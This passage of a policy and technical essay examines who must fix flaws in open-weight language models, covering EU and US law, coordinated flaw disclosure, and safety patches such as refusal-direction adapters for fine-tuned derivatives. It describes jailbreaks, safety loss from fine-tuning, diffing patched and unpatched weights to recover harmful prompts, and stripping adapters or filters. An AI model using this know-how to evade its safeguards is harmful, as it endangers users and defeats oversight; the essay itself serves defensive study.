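The Act's most demanding rules on repairs cover high-risk systems, which include some medical devices and some systems used in public services. The European Union delayed the start of most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly. A deep repair could count as such a change, so some providers may prefer a small fix. Public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

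Once the rules apply, providers will have to take corrective action, and deployers will have to tell others about a risk and suspend the system, as Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarizes. The separate duty to report serious incidents formally began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. That duty covers little for now because the rules that define high-risk systems have not started.

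Under draft guidance on those reports, nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect the later search for causes until the authorities know about the incident, so an urgent patch may have to wait, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A deployer must tell the provider within 24 hours. If it cannot reach the provider in that time, it takes on the provider's duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. This could easily happen to an operator that had downloaded a finished assistant from an anonymous account. Medical devices have their own incident reports, so the AI Act requires reports on them only for violations of fundamental rights.

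National authorities, not the AI Office, will supervise most systems that one organization builds on another's model. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for this work.

### State law, product liability and licences

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law targets catastrophic harm and would be unlikely to cover an assistant that misstates a drug dose. It also does not require developers to fix copies of their models that other people run.

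The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, comes closer to a duty to patch. A manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a missing safety update if the update was within its control. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. It is unclear how courts will apply "control" to a developer who can publish new weights but cannot install them.

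Licences are contracts between the developer and everyone who downloads the model, so they could in principle require patching. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. OpenAI released gpt-oss "as is" under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such clause and no promise of fixes.

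Even a strict licence works only if someone enforces it. Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rightsholder or its delegate can enforce a licence, and that nobody has set up a way to pay for enforcement. A developer would first have to discover that an operator was running an old version. Restrictive terms may also drive users to models with fewer conditions, which are not necessarily safer.

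### Who should carry the duty

One camp wants developers to bear the main duty before release. CFG argues that developers should publish open weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. It also argues that more capable models should meet stricter conditions. At present, each developer decides for itself. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing and fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

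There is also a technical reason to act early. In research by the UK AI Security Institute and others, removing harmful material from the training data was over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defenses added after training.

But developers cannot test for a flaw that does not exist yet, and no check on the base model would have found the one a health service later introduced with its own letters. Filtering also has limits. Casper and colleagues report that it works better at removing knowledge of a whole scientific field than at changing a simple tendency such as toxicity. Developers may not be able to filter out bad dosing advice, since the assistant needs to know about medicines. Supporters can reply that the release decision is the last moment when one party controls every copy, so a check that catches only some flaws is still very useful. They can also point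 to staged release, in which a developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later. If ordinary users find flaws in the first stage, the developer can still withdraw the model.

Others would put the duty on whoever modifies or deploys the model, because these parties choose the use, see the results and control the copy. Partnership on AI doubts that open weights make the resulting applications more toxic, biased or open to misuse, and wants safeguards in applications whether the model is open or closed. But safety work is expensive for small organizations, and a statute will not give a service the skill to diagnose a flaw. A service without that skill might stop using AI or hide the problem.

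A sensible answer is to require less of the operator, perhaps only to stop or restrict a system that appears dangerous and to return to a previous version where there is one. The Act's future rule for deployers is roughly similar, since it requires them to suspend use and give notice. But patients who rely on the assistant at night would lose it, and a service with nothing to replace it will be slow to switch it off.

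The remaining option is to divide the work by contract. A written agreement can specify who tests, who keeps old versions and how quickly a fix must arrive, details that no general law can settle for every case. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Gao that it is hard to draw a single clear line of responsibility, and that suppliers, the organizations using AI and governments have to share that responsibility. The amended AI Act relies partly on contracts. When its high-risk rules start, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model will need a written agreement on information, technical access and other help. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even open ones.

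That seems hard to do for a model that anyone can download, because the developer does not know who the other parties are and cannot negotiate over millions of downloads. A powerful supplier can also use its terms to escape its duties. Under the amended Act, if someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. One could reply that the operator can instead sign with a hosting company or a maintenance firm, and that 40 services buying together would have far more bargaining power than one.

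Much of this dispute arises because the sides have different flaws in mind. Duties before release help most with flaws that every copy will share, and hardly at all with those introduced by a bad local fine-tune. Only operators can stop a running copy, whatever caused the flaw. Contracts can provide the engineering that small operators lack, but only if those operators and the providers have already found each other.

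### Two flaws in the 40 health services

Suppose first that an assistant recommends a dangerous dose whenever a patient gives their weight in pounds, and that a fresh copy of the base model does the same. All 40 services should assume they have the flaw. Each can filter out dosing questions or turn the assistant off that afternoon. If 12 use the same hosting company, that company can protect all 12 with one change. The upstream developer can retrain the model, and the hub can put a warning on the old version, but the other 28 services will each have to install the new weights and repeat any fine-tuning.

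In December 2026 the AI Act gives none of these parties a clear duty to make that repair. If the model has systemic risk and the harm counts as a serious incident, the developer must report it along with possible corrective measures. If the model is one without systemic risk under a free licence, the developer does not even have to give the services documentation. If the services' assistants count as high-risk systems, the services' own duties as providers and deployers have not yet begun. A harmed patient may still have a claim under medical or liability law, which probably gives a service a stronger reason to make the repair than anything in the Act.

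For the second flaw, suppose one service fine-tuned its assistant on its own appointment letters. Many of the letters told surgical patients to stop taking blood thinners, and the assistant now gives this advice to people coming in for an eye test. The base model does not, so the upstream developer has nothing to correct, and the hub has never seen the fine-tuned version. The service can solve the problem alone by restoring the version from before the fine-tuning, if it kept it. It should also save a copy of the flawed version so that somebody can work out later what went wrong.

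The fine-tuning was far too small to make the service the provider of a new general-purpose model. If the assistant is a medical device in the high-risk category, the service, as its provider, will have to take corrective action once the new rules apply. Until then, the AI Act leaves the repair to the service's judgment. If three neighboring services copied its version to save themselves work, their assistants now give the same advice, and perhaps only the first service knows they have copies.

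## Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

Once an engineer at one of the 40 health services traces the weight-in-pounds dosing flaw to the base model, the other 39 services need to hear about it quickly. So do the upstream developer, the company that hosts 12 of the assistants, and every organization outside health care that built something on the same model. The engineer has never heard of most of those organizations. Software security has dealt with a similar problem for about 30 years, and people building reporting systems for AI have borrowed heavily from it.

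### Coordinated disclosure in software

In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a person who finds a security flaw in a program tells the vendor privately. The two agree on a date to publish it, which gives the vendor time to write a patch. If all goes well, users learn about the flaw and the patch together. When several vendors have the same flaw, or a vendor does not answer, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Published flaws get a number in a shared catalog called CVE, and many also get a severity score. An administrator can look up the number to see which versions have the flaw and check whether any of them are installed.

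*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that outside reports improve security and greatly speed up the release of patches. Governments have also written the practice into law. For example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt it.

This procedure is harder to apply to AI. A given version of a program normally either has a flaw or doesn't, but a language model may give the dangerous answer once in 20 tries, so a developer who tries the prompt a few times can honestly conclude that nothing is wrong.

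Software disclosure also works best when one vendor owns the flawed code. If a jailbreak works on models from four developers, the finder has to report it to each of them, because the companies that receive AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default.

Nobody can write a complete list of affected versions for a popular open-weight model, because private fine-tunes never appear in the public family trees. With a closed model, the company can change the model behind a product without telling users, so an outsider may not know which version gave a bad answer and may be unable to reproduce the answer after a fix.

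### From one node to the others

The engineer should first record the exact question and answer, the date, the model and version, and how they accessed it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether someone used a website, a programming interface or another company's product, and in which country, because laws differ between countries. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

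An operator that runs its own copy of the model should include in the report a fingerprint of the weights file (a short code that changes if the file does) and describe its fine-tuning, standing instructions, filters and settings. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes AI testers for concentrating on models and neglecting the surrounding systems. The same mistake would spoil a flaw report, because another service with identical weights and a better filter may never give the bad answer. The engineer should also replace the patient's message with an invented one that produces the same result, to keep private information out of the report.

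Reproducing the flaw means measuring how often it happens. If the bad answer appears with probability *p*, the chance of missing it in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5%, ten tries will all miss it about 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 tries. A report of six bad answers in 120 tries is therefore much more useful than a screenshot. The organizers of a flaw-reporting exercise at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference asked for statistically valid reports and had an independent panel settle disputes.

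The other services can use the same arithmetic to check themselves, but a clean result does not rule out the flaw. If the flaw appears 1% of the time, 59 tries will miss it more often than not. At that rate, a service that gets 1,000 such questions a day would give about ten dangerous answers daily.

To classify the flaw, the engineer needs to find out whether it has already hurt someone and whether an attacker could exploit it. Jailbreaks may get a common severity scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 2026) reports on a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. It would be a poor way to rate the dosing flaw, which could kill someone without any attacker being involved.

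Who should receive a report depends on what caused the flaw. A flaw inherited from the upstream model should be reported to that model's developer, the model hub, the hosting companies and every operator known to use the model. A flaw from local fine-tuning should be reported to anyone who copied the fine-tuned version. Jailbreaks should also be reported to developers of unrelated models. A legally required report to an authority is separate and does not warn other operators.

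The parties then need a disclosure date. With one vendor, two people can negotiate it, but with 40 operators somebody has to propose a date and hold everyone to it, which is a good reason to involve a coordinator. The engineer should also say whether the flaw is already public. Coordinators and developers told Longpre and colleagues that this information is critical for setting priorities, but only two of the forms the team examined, CERT's and Google's, include a question about it.

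An email to a shared inbox counts as notice only once someone answers it. The engineer should ask each service to name a contact and to say whether its assistant has the flaw and what it has done in the meantime, and should phone any that don't reply. Most of the 40 services have no engineer, so the message should start with something a manager can do, such as turning off dosing questions, and put the test results further down.

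### FLARE-AI

That is a lot of work for someone who may have found the flaw by accident. To reduce it, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. They presented it in 2026 after comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT and several groups that keep AI incident databases.

The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. Many AI researchers did not know some of the forms existed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

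The table gives eight of the 12, as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Reporting form | Whose systems | What it accepts | Fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 | No |
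| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 19 | Yes |
| CERT | Anyone's | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Anyone's | Security incidents | 28–45 | No |
| OECD | Anyone's | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 29 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone's | Incidents | 53 | No |

The dosing flaw fits badly into several of these. It is neither a break-in nor a trick, so a security vulnerability form may be the wrong place to report it. The incident databases would accept it, but they mainly record problems rather than repair them.

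FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw and sorts them with three yes-or-no questions. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

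The result is a structured report that software can read and sort. When the report names a model, FLARE-AI suggests sending it to that model's developer and to relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses from dozens of such organizations, and the system sends the same report to each one chosen. Reporters who prefer to send the report themselves can download it instead. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, which avoids creating a central store of unrepaired flaws that would attract attackers.

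This could save the engineer several hours of form-filling. It probably would not reach the other 39 services, because naming a base model does not reveal who has fine-tuned it. Longpre and colleagues name flaws that spread through fine-tuning as a problem for future work. They also expect small developers to find it harder to connect their own systems to the machine-readable reports.

Nobody has yet measured how FLARE-AI affects the number of reports, the speed of sorting them or the time to a repair. Security researchers did test the usability of early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to changes in the form.

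### Whom to tell before the fix is public

A jailbreak description good enough for an operator to test is also good enough for an attacker to use. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *q* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a thousand, an invented and perhaps optimistic figure, the chance of a leak is 0.6% with six recipients, about 4% with 40, and 95% with 3,000.

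Giving thousands of small operators early notice of a jailbreak is close to publishing it. But if the finder tells only six large companies, everyone else keeps running a flawed model without knowing it. The small operators then learn about the jailbreak on the disclosure date, at the same time as attackers and after the large companies have protected themselves.

A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the old and corrected versions, put the same few thousand harmful requests to both, and keep the ones that only the old version answers. This is an inference, but the problem is well known in ordinary software. Saini's *Security and Vendor response*, a 2026 account for the open-technology group OpenUK, reports the industry's view that an attacker can turn a published patch into a working attack within hours.

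Saini says several companies have responded by giving some customers the fix early. Chainguard, a software security company, launched a coalition called Athena in June 2026, with members including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase. Members submit flaws they have found in open-source software, often with AI, and choose how widely to share each one and how long to keep it secret. Chainguard then gives members repaired software before the flaw is made public. At launch, it reported over 2,000 patches across 500 projects.

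IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell works in a similar way. Its top tier was open only to financial companies at first, with health care to follow in a later phase. OpenAI's Daybreak instead restricts access to the models that are best at finding flaws, although a smaller part of the program helps volunteers who maintain open-source projects fix flaws directly.

Saini does not think the reasoning behind these schemes is obviously wrong, and I see no easy reply to it, because a smaller group does keep secrets better. But organizations able to pay are safe first, on software that everybody uses. Red Hat promises to send its fixes back to the original projects, which should eventually help everyone. However, no vendor publishes how long the public waits after members receive a fix, or what share of the flaws ever gets a public fix. Without those two figures, outsiders cannot tell whether members get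 a short head start or a permanent advantage.

An AI coordinator that copied this model could easily leave out the 40 health services, so it matters whether a particular flaw is worth keeping secret. Keeping the dosing flaw secret would protect nobody, because patients run into it just by giving their weight in pounds, so the engineer should tell all 39 services at once. The same goes for a jailbreak that is already on social media, where people often post them.

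If a jailbreak is still private, the coordinator could immediately tell every operator what protective step to take, such as switching off a feature, but share the triggering prompt only with those building the fix. An operator without the prompt couldn't check whether its own node has the flaw or whether the protective step worked. The coordinator could run the test for the operator if given access, but that would take staff and trust. An operator may also reasonably hesitate to switch off a useful feature when it isn't allowed to see the danger.

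### What developers share with each other

Large developers share information about some flaws privately. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the companies in the pilot as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing their models.

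According to the Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared security vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks. This qualifies the finding by Longpre and colleagues that developers rarely appear to share reports with competitors, though both can be true because outsiders would see little of a confidential exchange. The Forum says the sharing has improved its members' safety, but it does not say how many flaws were shared or repaired.

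A health service cannot join. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models, and hopes to distribute safety tools more widely. Until then, a small operator benefits only if its upstream developer learns of a jailbreak through the Forum and publishes a better model. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models many organizations could be running, are not among the six companies. The agreement also focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the dosing flaw would probably fall outside it.

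The Forum defends this narrow scope by arguing that companies share more when they trust the recipients and know what the information is for. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or lawsuits, and argues that sharing should not automatically trigger a duty to report to the authorities. As an industry body, the Forum has an obvious interest in saying this, but the health services face the same problem on a smaller scale. If one service writes to 39 others about dangerous doses, an injured patient's lawyer might use that letter in a lawsuit.

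Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body to set safety standards, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

### Government-backed sharing

The United States has announced several information-sharing programs, most of which cover cybersecurity in general. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities within its partnership with industry. The White House also ordered a dedicated AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The center was still under discussion in February 2026 and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). It does not appear to have opened since.

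The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle in July, and it is already operating. It collects reports of software vulnerabilities, removes duplicates and decides which flaws need fixing first. AI models now find many of these vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, participation is voluntary and Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE, a platform run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT.

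Gold Eagle looks for flaws in software and is not set up to handle AI models that give unsafe answers. It might help a health service whose model-serving program has a security hole, but nothing in the launch material suggests it would accept a report of the dosing flaw. Even for software flaws, Geller reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that many experts called the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. In late July, K&L Gates wrote in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that it had found no official guidance on how a company could take part or what would remain confidential.

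The legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American organizations from some liability when they exchange information about cyber threats and defenses, but it expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. A White House task force on AI discussed standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information on November 12 but adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The agency CISA, which has the most experience working with operators, has been missing from public discussions of the task force, as Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

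Health organizations share information about security threats through their own center, Health-ISAC. Its chief security officer, Errol Weiss, has complained that a new government-industry council lacks the liability protection its predecessor offered. Companies had relied on that protection to talk candidly about their weaknesses, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

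A small operator can send a warning much more easily than it can receive one. Eight of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accept reports about anybody's AI, so a health service could already use one. But none of the sharing programs described here clearly offers that service advance notice when somebody else finds a flaw in its model. For now, the engineer's most reliable way to reach the other 39 is probably to telephone them, if someone has kept a list of names and numbers.

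## Making a fix that independent operators can install

The other 39 services may switch off dosing questions in response to a warning, but their patients will want the feature back. Each service then needs a fix that works on its own version of the model and that it can remove if something goes wrong.

### Five kinds of fix

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Likely side effects | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
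| Changed instructions | Minutes | Any assistant that takes standing instructions | Few, but the model may not follow them | Restore the old text |
| Input or output filter | Hours or days | Any model, though some filters suit only one derivative | Blocks some harmless requests | Switch it off |
| Small add-on to the model | Minutes or hours to make, seconds to load | Usually one model or the derivatives of one base | More refusals, with uneven results across derivatives | Unload it |
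| Retrained release | Often months | Operators that move to the new weights | May change unrelated behavior | Go back to the old weights, if the operator kept them |
| Withdrawal from a hub | Minutes | New downloads only | Operators lose a source of the old version | Post the model again |

The quickest fix for the dosing flaw would be an instruction telling the assistant to ask for the patient's weight in kilograms. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a general instruction, "Generate safe responses", made models only slightly less toxic. The instruction about kilograms would probably work better, because the model wouldn't have to judge what is safe.

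A filter works outside the model, on its inputs or outputs. One service could write a filter that converts pounds to kilograms, and the other 39 could use it regardless of their fine-tuning. Filters against harmful requests are harder to share, because a general-purpose classifier may miss failures specific to one fine-tuned version. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a system that measures how fine-tuning has changed a model's internal activity and generates a small classifier for that model. The classifier diverts harmful requests to a refusal and leaves the model unchanged. On fine-tuned versions of two models, this cut harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%, while accuracy on the models' own tasks stayed within 1% of its previous level on average.

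An add-on changes how the model behaves without replacing its weights. Arif and colleagues trained a prefix, a run of 50 artificial tokens that the software places before every request, to make a flawed model behave like a safer one. On Llama 2, the prefix cut a toxicity score by 69% and increased running time by 2.5%. A conventional adapter with about 200 times as many parameters cut the score by 73% but increased running time by 24%.

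Patches made separately may not work together. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxicity and another against gender bias. The toxicity prefix alone cut the rate of toxic responses to deliberately provocative prompts from 100% to 43%, but averaging the two prefixes returned it to 100%. Training a single prefix on both problems, while mixing in earlier examples, brought the rate to 58%. So if two organizations each publish a patch, someone may have to train a combined one.

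A retrained release can repair the model itself, but Arif and colleagues note that developers typically publish major versions only once or twice a year. Operators that fine-tuned the old version also have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one. They may no longer have the data they used, and operators that downloaded a model that someone else had fine-tuned never had it.

Withdrawing a model from a hub doesn't fix copies that are already running. It could also hinder repairs, because an operator that didn't keep the old version may need to download it again to undo a bad patch.

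Most research on patches is about making models refuse harmful requests. That would help with a poisoning question, but a patient who asks for the right dose should get a correct answer, and a patch that only strengthens refusals might prevent that. For the dosing flaw, converting the units is probably the best temporary fix, followed by retraining.

### Why one fix may not suit every derivative

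Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. A service could cause this damage with a small batch of appointment letters, and screening them for toxic content would not reveal the problem. The damage could recur when the service repeats its fine-tuning on a corrected release.

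Many patches rely on a *refusal direction*. A model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers, and harmful requests tend to shift those numbers in a consistent direction relative to harmless ones. Researchers estimate this direction by averaging the numbers for each group and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. Shifting the numbers further in this direction makes the model refuse more often.

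Fine-tuning can shift a model's refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction in three models and found that it drifted in all of them, with the largest shift early in training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) considers several ways fine-tuning could weaken refusals: harmful requests might activate the original direction less strongly, the direction might change, or the new task might interfere with it. Amplifying the original direction should help if the signal has only weakened, but it could do little if the model now represents refusal differently.

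Researchers disagree about how widely one correction can be applied. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, trained pairs of adapters for eight professional fields. The adapters in each pair differed only in whether their training included safety examples, so subtracting one from the other gave the exact correction that the unsafe adapter needed. Corrections for different fields were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

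Arazzi and colleagues therefore built a network that calculates a separate correction for each adapter. Across seven base models, it reduced the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%, and the corrected adapters kept about 88% of their knowledge by the team's measure. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters downloaded from a public hub. The publisher has to train a separate network for each base model, but an operator can then apply it without any training data.

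Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, got better results from a shared direction. They took the refusal direction from each of two base models and added it to five public derivatives for medicine, law and finance. In a preliminary test on a medical version of Llama 2, one type of jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time without a patch, 25% with the derivative's own refusal direction and 4% with the base model's. The fine-tuned model's earlier layers produced a weaker refusal signal, which the patch compensated for in later layers.

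The patch helped some models much more than others. In a finance version of Gemma 2, 72% of harmful requests about finance succeeded before the patch and 7% after it. In a finance version of Llama 2, the rate fell only from 8.5% to 7.1%, and two kinds of general attack worked as well as before. Wrongful refusals of ordinary instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, compared with average increases of 7.5 to 94 points for five other methods. Scores on tests of the derivatives' own fields barely fell, but the Gemma finance model lost five points on a reading comprehension test.

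Part of the disagreement comes from the starting models. Arazzi and colleagues mostly used models with no safety training, so their corrections had to create refusals. Chhabra and colleagues restored refusals that fine-tuning had weakened, which is closer to what the health services would need. But this does not explain everything, because Arazzi and colleagues also tested derivatives of safety-trained models. On those, two existing methods based on a single estimated correction removed only 14% and 19% of successful attacks.

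Chhabra and colleagues also had to adjust the strength of the patch and one other setting for each derivative. An engineer can do that for one assistant, but a patch that 40 services can install unchanged has to work with fixed settings.

### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, tested a patch with fixed settings in *Safety Direction Adapter*. Making the patch requires an *aligned* base model, one that has already had safety training, but no further training.

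The maker first gives the base model harmful and harmless prompts and records its internal state at the end of each one. The maker then subtracts the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a safety direction, and scales it to length 1. For their main results, Han and Takahashi use a separate direction for each layer of the model. This takes a minute or two on one older graphics processor for models with one to two billion parameters.

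The maker then calculates a change to selected weight matrices:

ΔW = λ · v · (vᵀW)

Here *W* is a weight matrix, *v* is the safety direction and λ sets the strength. The row vᵀW measures how much each input to the matrix contributes to its output along *v*. Multiplying this row by *v* and λ gives the patch, which adds a fraction λ of that contribution again. The patch changes an output *h* to *h* + λ(*v*·*h*)*v*. With λ = 0.2, the part of the output along the safety direction grows by 20% and the rest stays the same. These results are exact only for the base model, because a derivative's matrices differ somewhat from those used to calculate the patch.

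The change is a *rank-1* update, a matrix produced by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, the maker has to store 4,000 numbers instead of four million. An operator can load the adapter onto any model derived from the same base, compare the assistant's answers with and without it, and then keep or unload it.

Han and Takahashi tested 14 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, on 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. Nine checkpoints belonged to the Llama 3.2 1B family and five to the Qwen3 1.7B family, and each family included one aligned original. They used about 60% of the prompts to find the safety directions and the rest to score the models.

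Fine-tuning had reduced the Llama derivatives' average safety score by about 4.9 points out of 100. The adapter raised it by about 8.5 points, so the patched models were slightly safer than the aligned original. But their average score was still only 59.3, meaning they complied with roughly 41% of the harmful requests. The adapter also made them slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

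The Qwen derivatives wrongly refused harmless requests about 20 points more often than the aligned original did, although their average safety had not fallen. The main version of the adapter raised safety by 3.5 points and resistance to cyber misuse by 9, but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 1.9. Another version, which applied a single direction throughout the model, raised resistance to cyber misuse by 26.8 points but left the Qwen models accepting fewer than 5% of the harmless test requests. In a separate test on Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, the main version raised safety by 5.6 points and lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6.

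Averages also hide derivatives that got worse. Three of the eight Llama derivatives lost between 1.1 and 2 points on the combined score, which gives equal weight to safety, cyber misuse, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability. For one of them, Han and Takahashi recalculated the safety direction using ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, instead of general-ability questions and requests that only look suspicious. The change turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. A patch for health services should therefore probably use patients' ordinary questions as its harmless examples.

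An operator cannot tell in advance which result it will get. One Llama derivative gained 6.5 points with a refusal direction that had moved far from the base model's, while a Qwen derivative with a nearly unchanged direction gained 0.1. Han and Takahashi expect that adjusting the patch for each derivative would improve some results, but then not every operator could simply load it.

The exact scores are uncertain because the three AI models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using one judge instead of the majority could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss. The scoring prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to build the patch, and Han and Takahashi did not test jailbreaks designed to defeat it.

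### SafetyLock and RESTA

SafetyLock is one of two methods from 2024 that also take a correction from a base model and reuse it on derivatives. It finds the parts of the model whose activity best distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones and pushes that activity toward the safe side. Zhu, Yang and colleagues reported in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) that it cut harmful responses from 60% to below 1% in models fine-tuned on toxic data. Making the correction took two to ten minutes, and applying it to each model took less than 0.01 seconds.

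RESTA trains an unsafe copy of the base model, subtracts the copy's weights from the original's, and adds a fraction of the difference to the derivative. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, reported that harmful responses fell from 18.6% to 5.1% after one common type of fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after another. The correction can be as large as the model, which makes it harder to distribute than a rank-1 adapter.

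Both teams had mainly tested derivatives they had fine-tuned themselves. Han and Takahashi applied all three methods to the eight public Llama derivatives. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Model | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
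| Derivatives, no patch | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

SafetyLock made the derivatives safer but much less useful. RESTA and the Safety Direction Adapter had the same average, but RESTA was better at accepting harmless requests and the adapter was better at refusing harmful ones. A health service might reasonably prefer RESTA, since patients ask many harmless questions that sound alarming. The comparison covers one family of very small models, and Han and Takahashi used a fixed, untuned strength for the two older methods. The models also did so badly on knowledge and reasoning that a further loss would be hard to see.

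### What a patch cannot prevent

A patch helps only operators who want it. Anyone who holds the weights can unload an adapter and, according to Casper and colleagues, trivially disable external filters.

Safety training inside the model isn't secure against modification either. In August 2026, University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* reported that a team led by the university and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, had defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 models it tested, which were among the most popular open-weight language models. Saad Hossain, who led the study, says in University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defenses do not appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe if someone modifies it. A colleague, Sirisha Rambhatla, adds that the weaknesses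 may not be unique to open models.

A patch installed as an adapter can still protect a health service's patients, because people who reach the assistant only through a chat window cannot unload the adapter, although they may still find a jailbreak that works despite it. Nothing the services install affects someone who downloads the original model and runs it at home.

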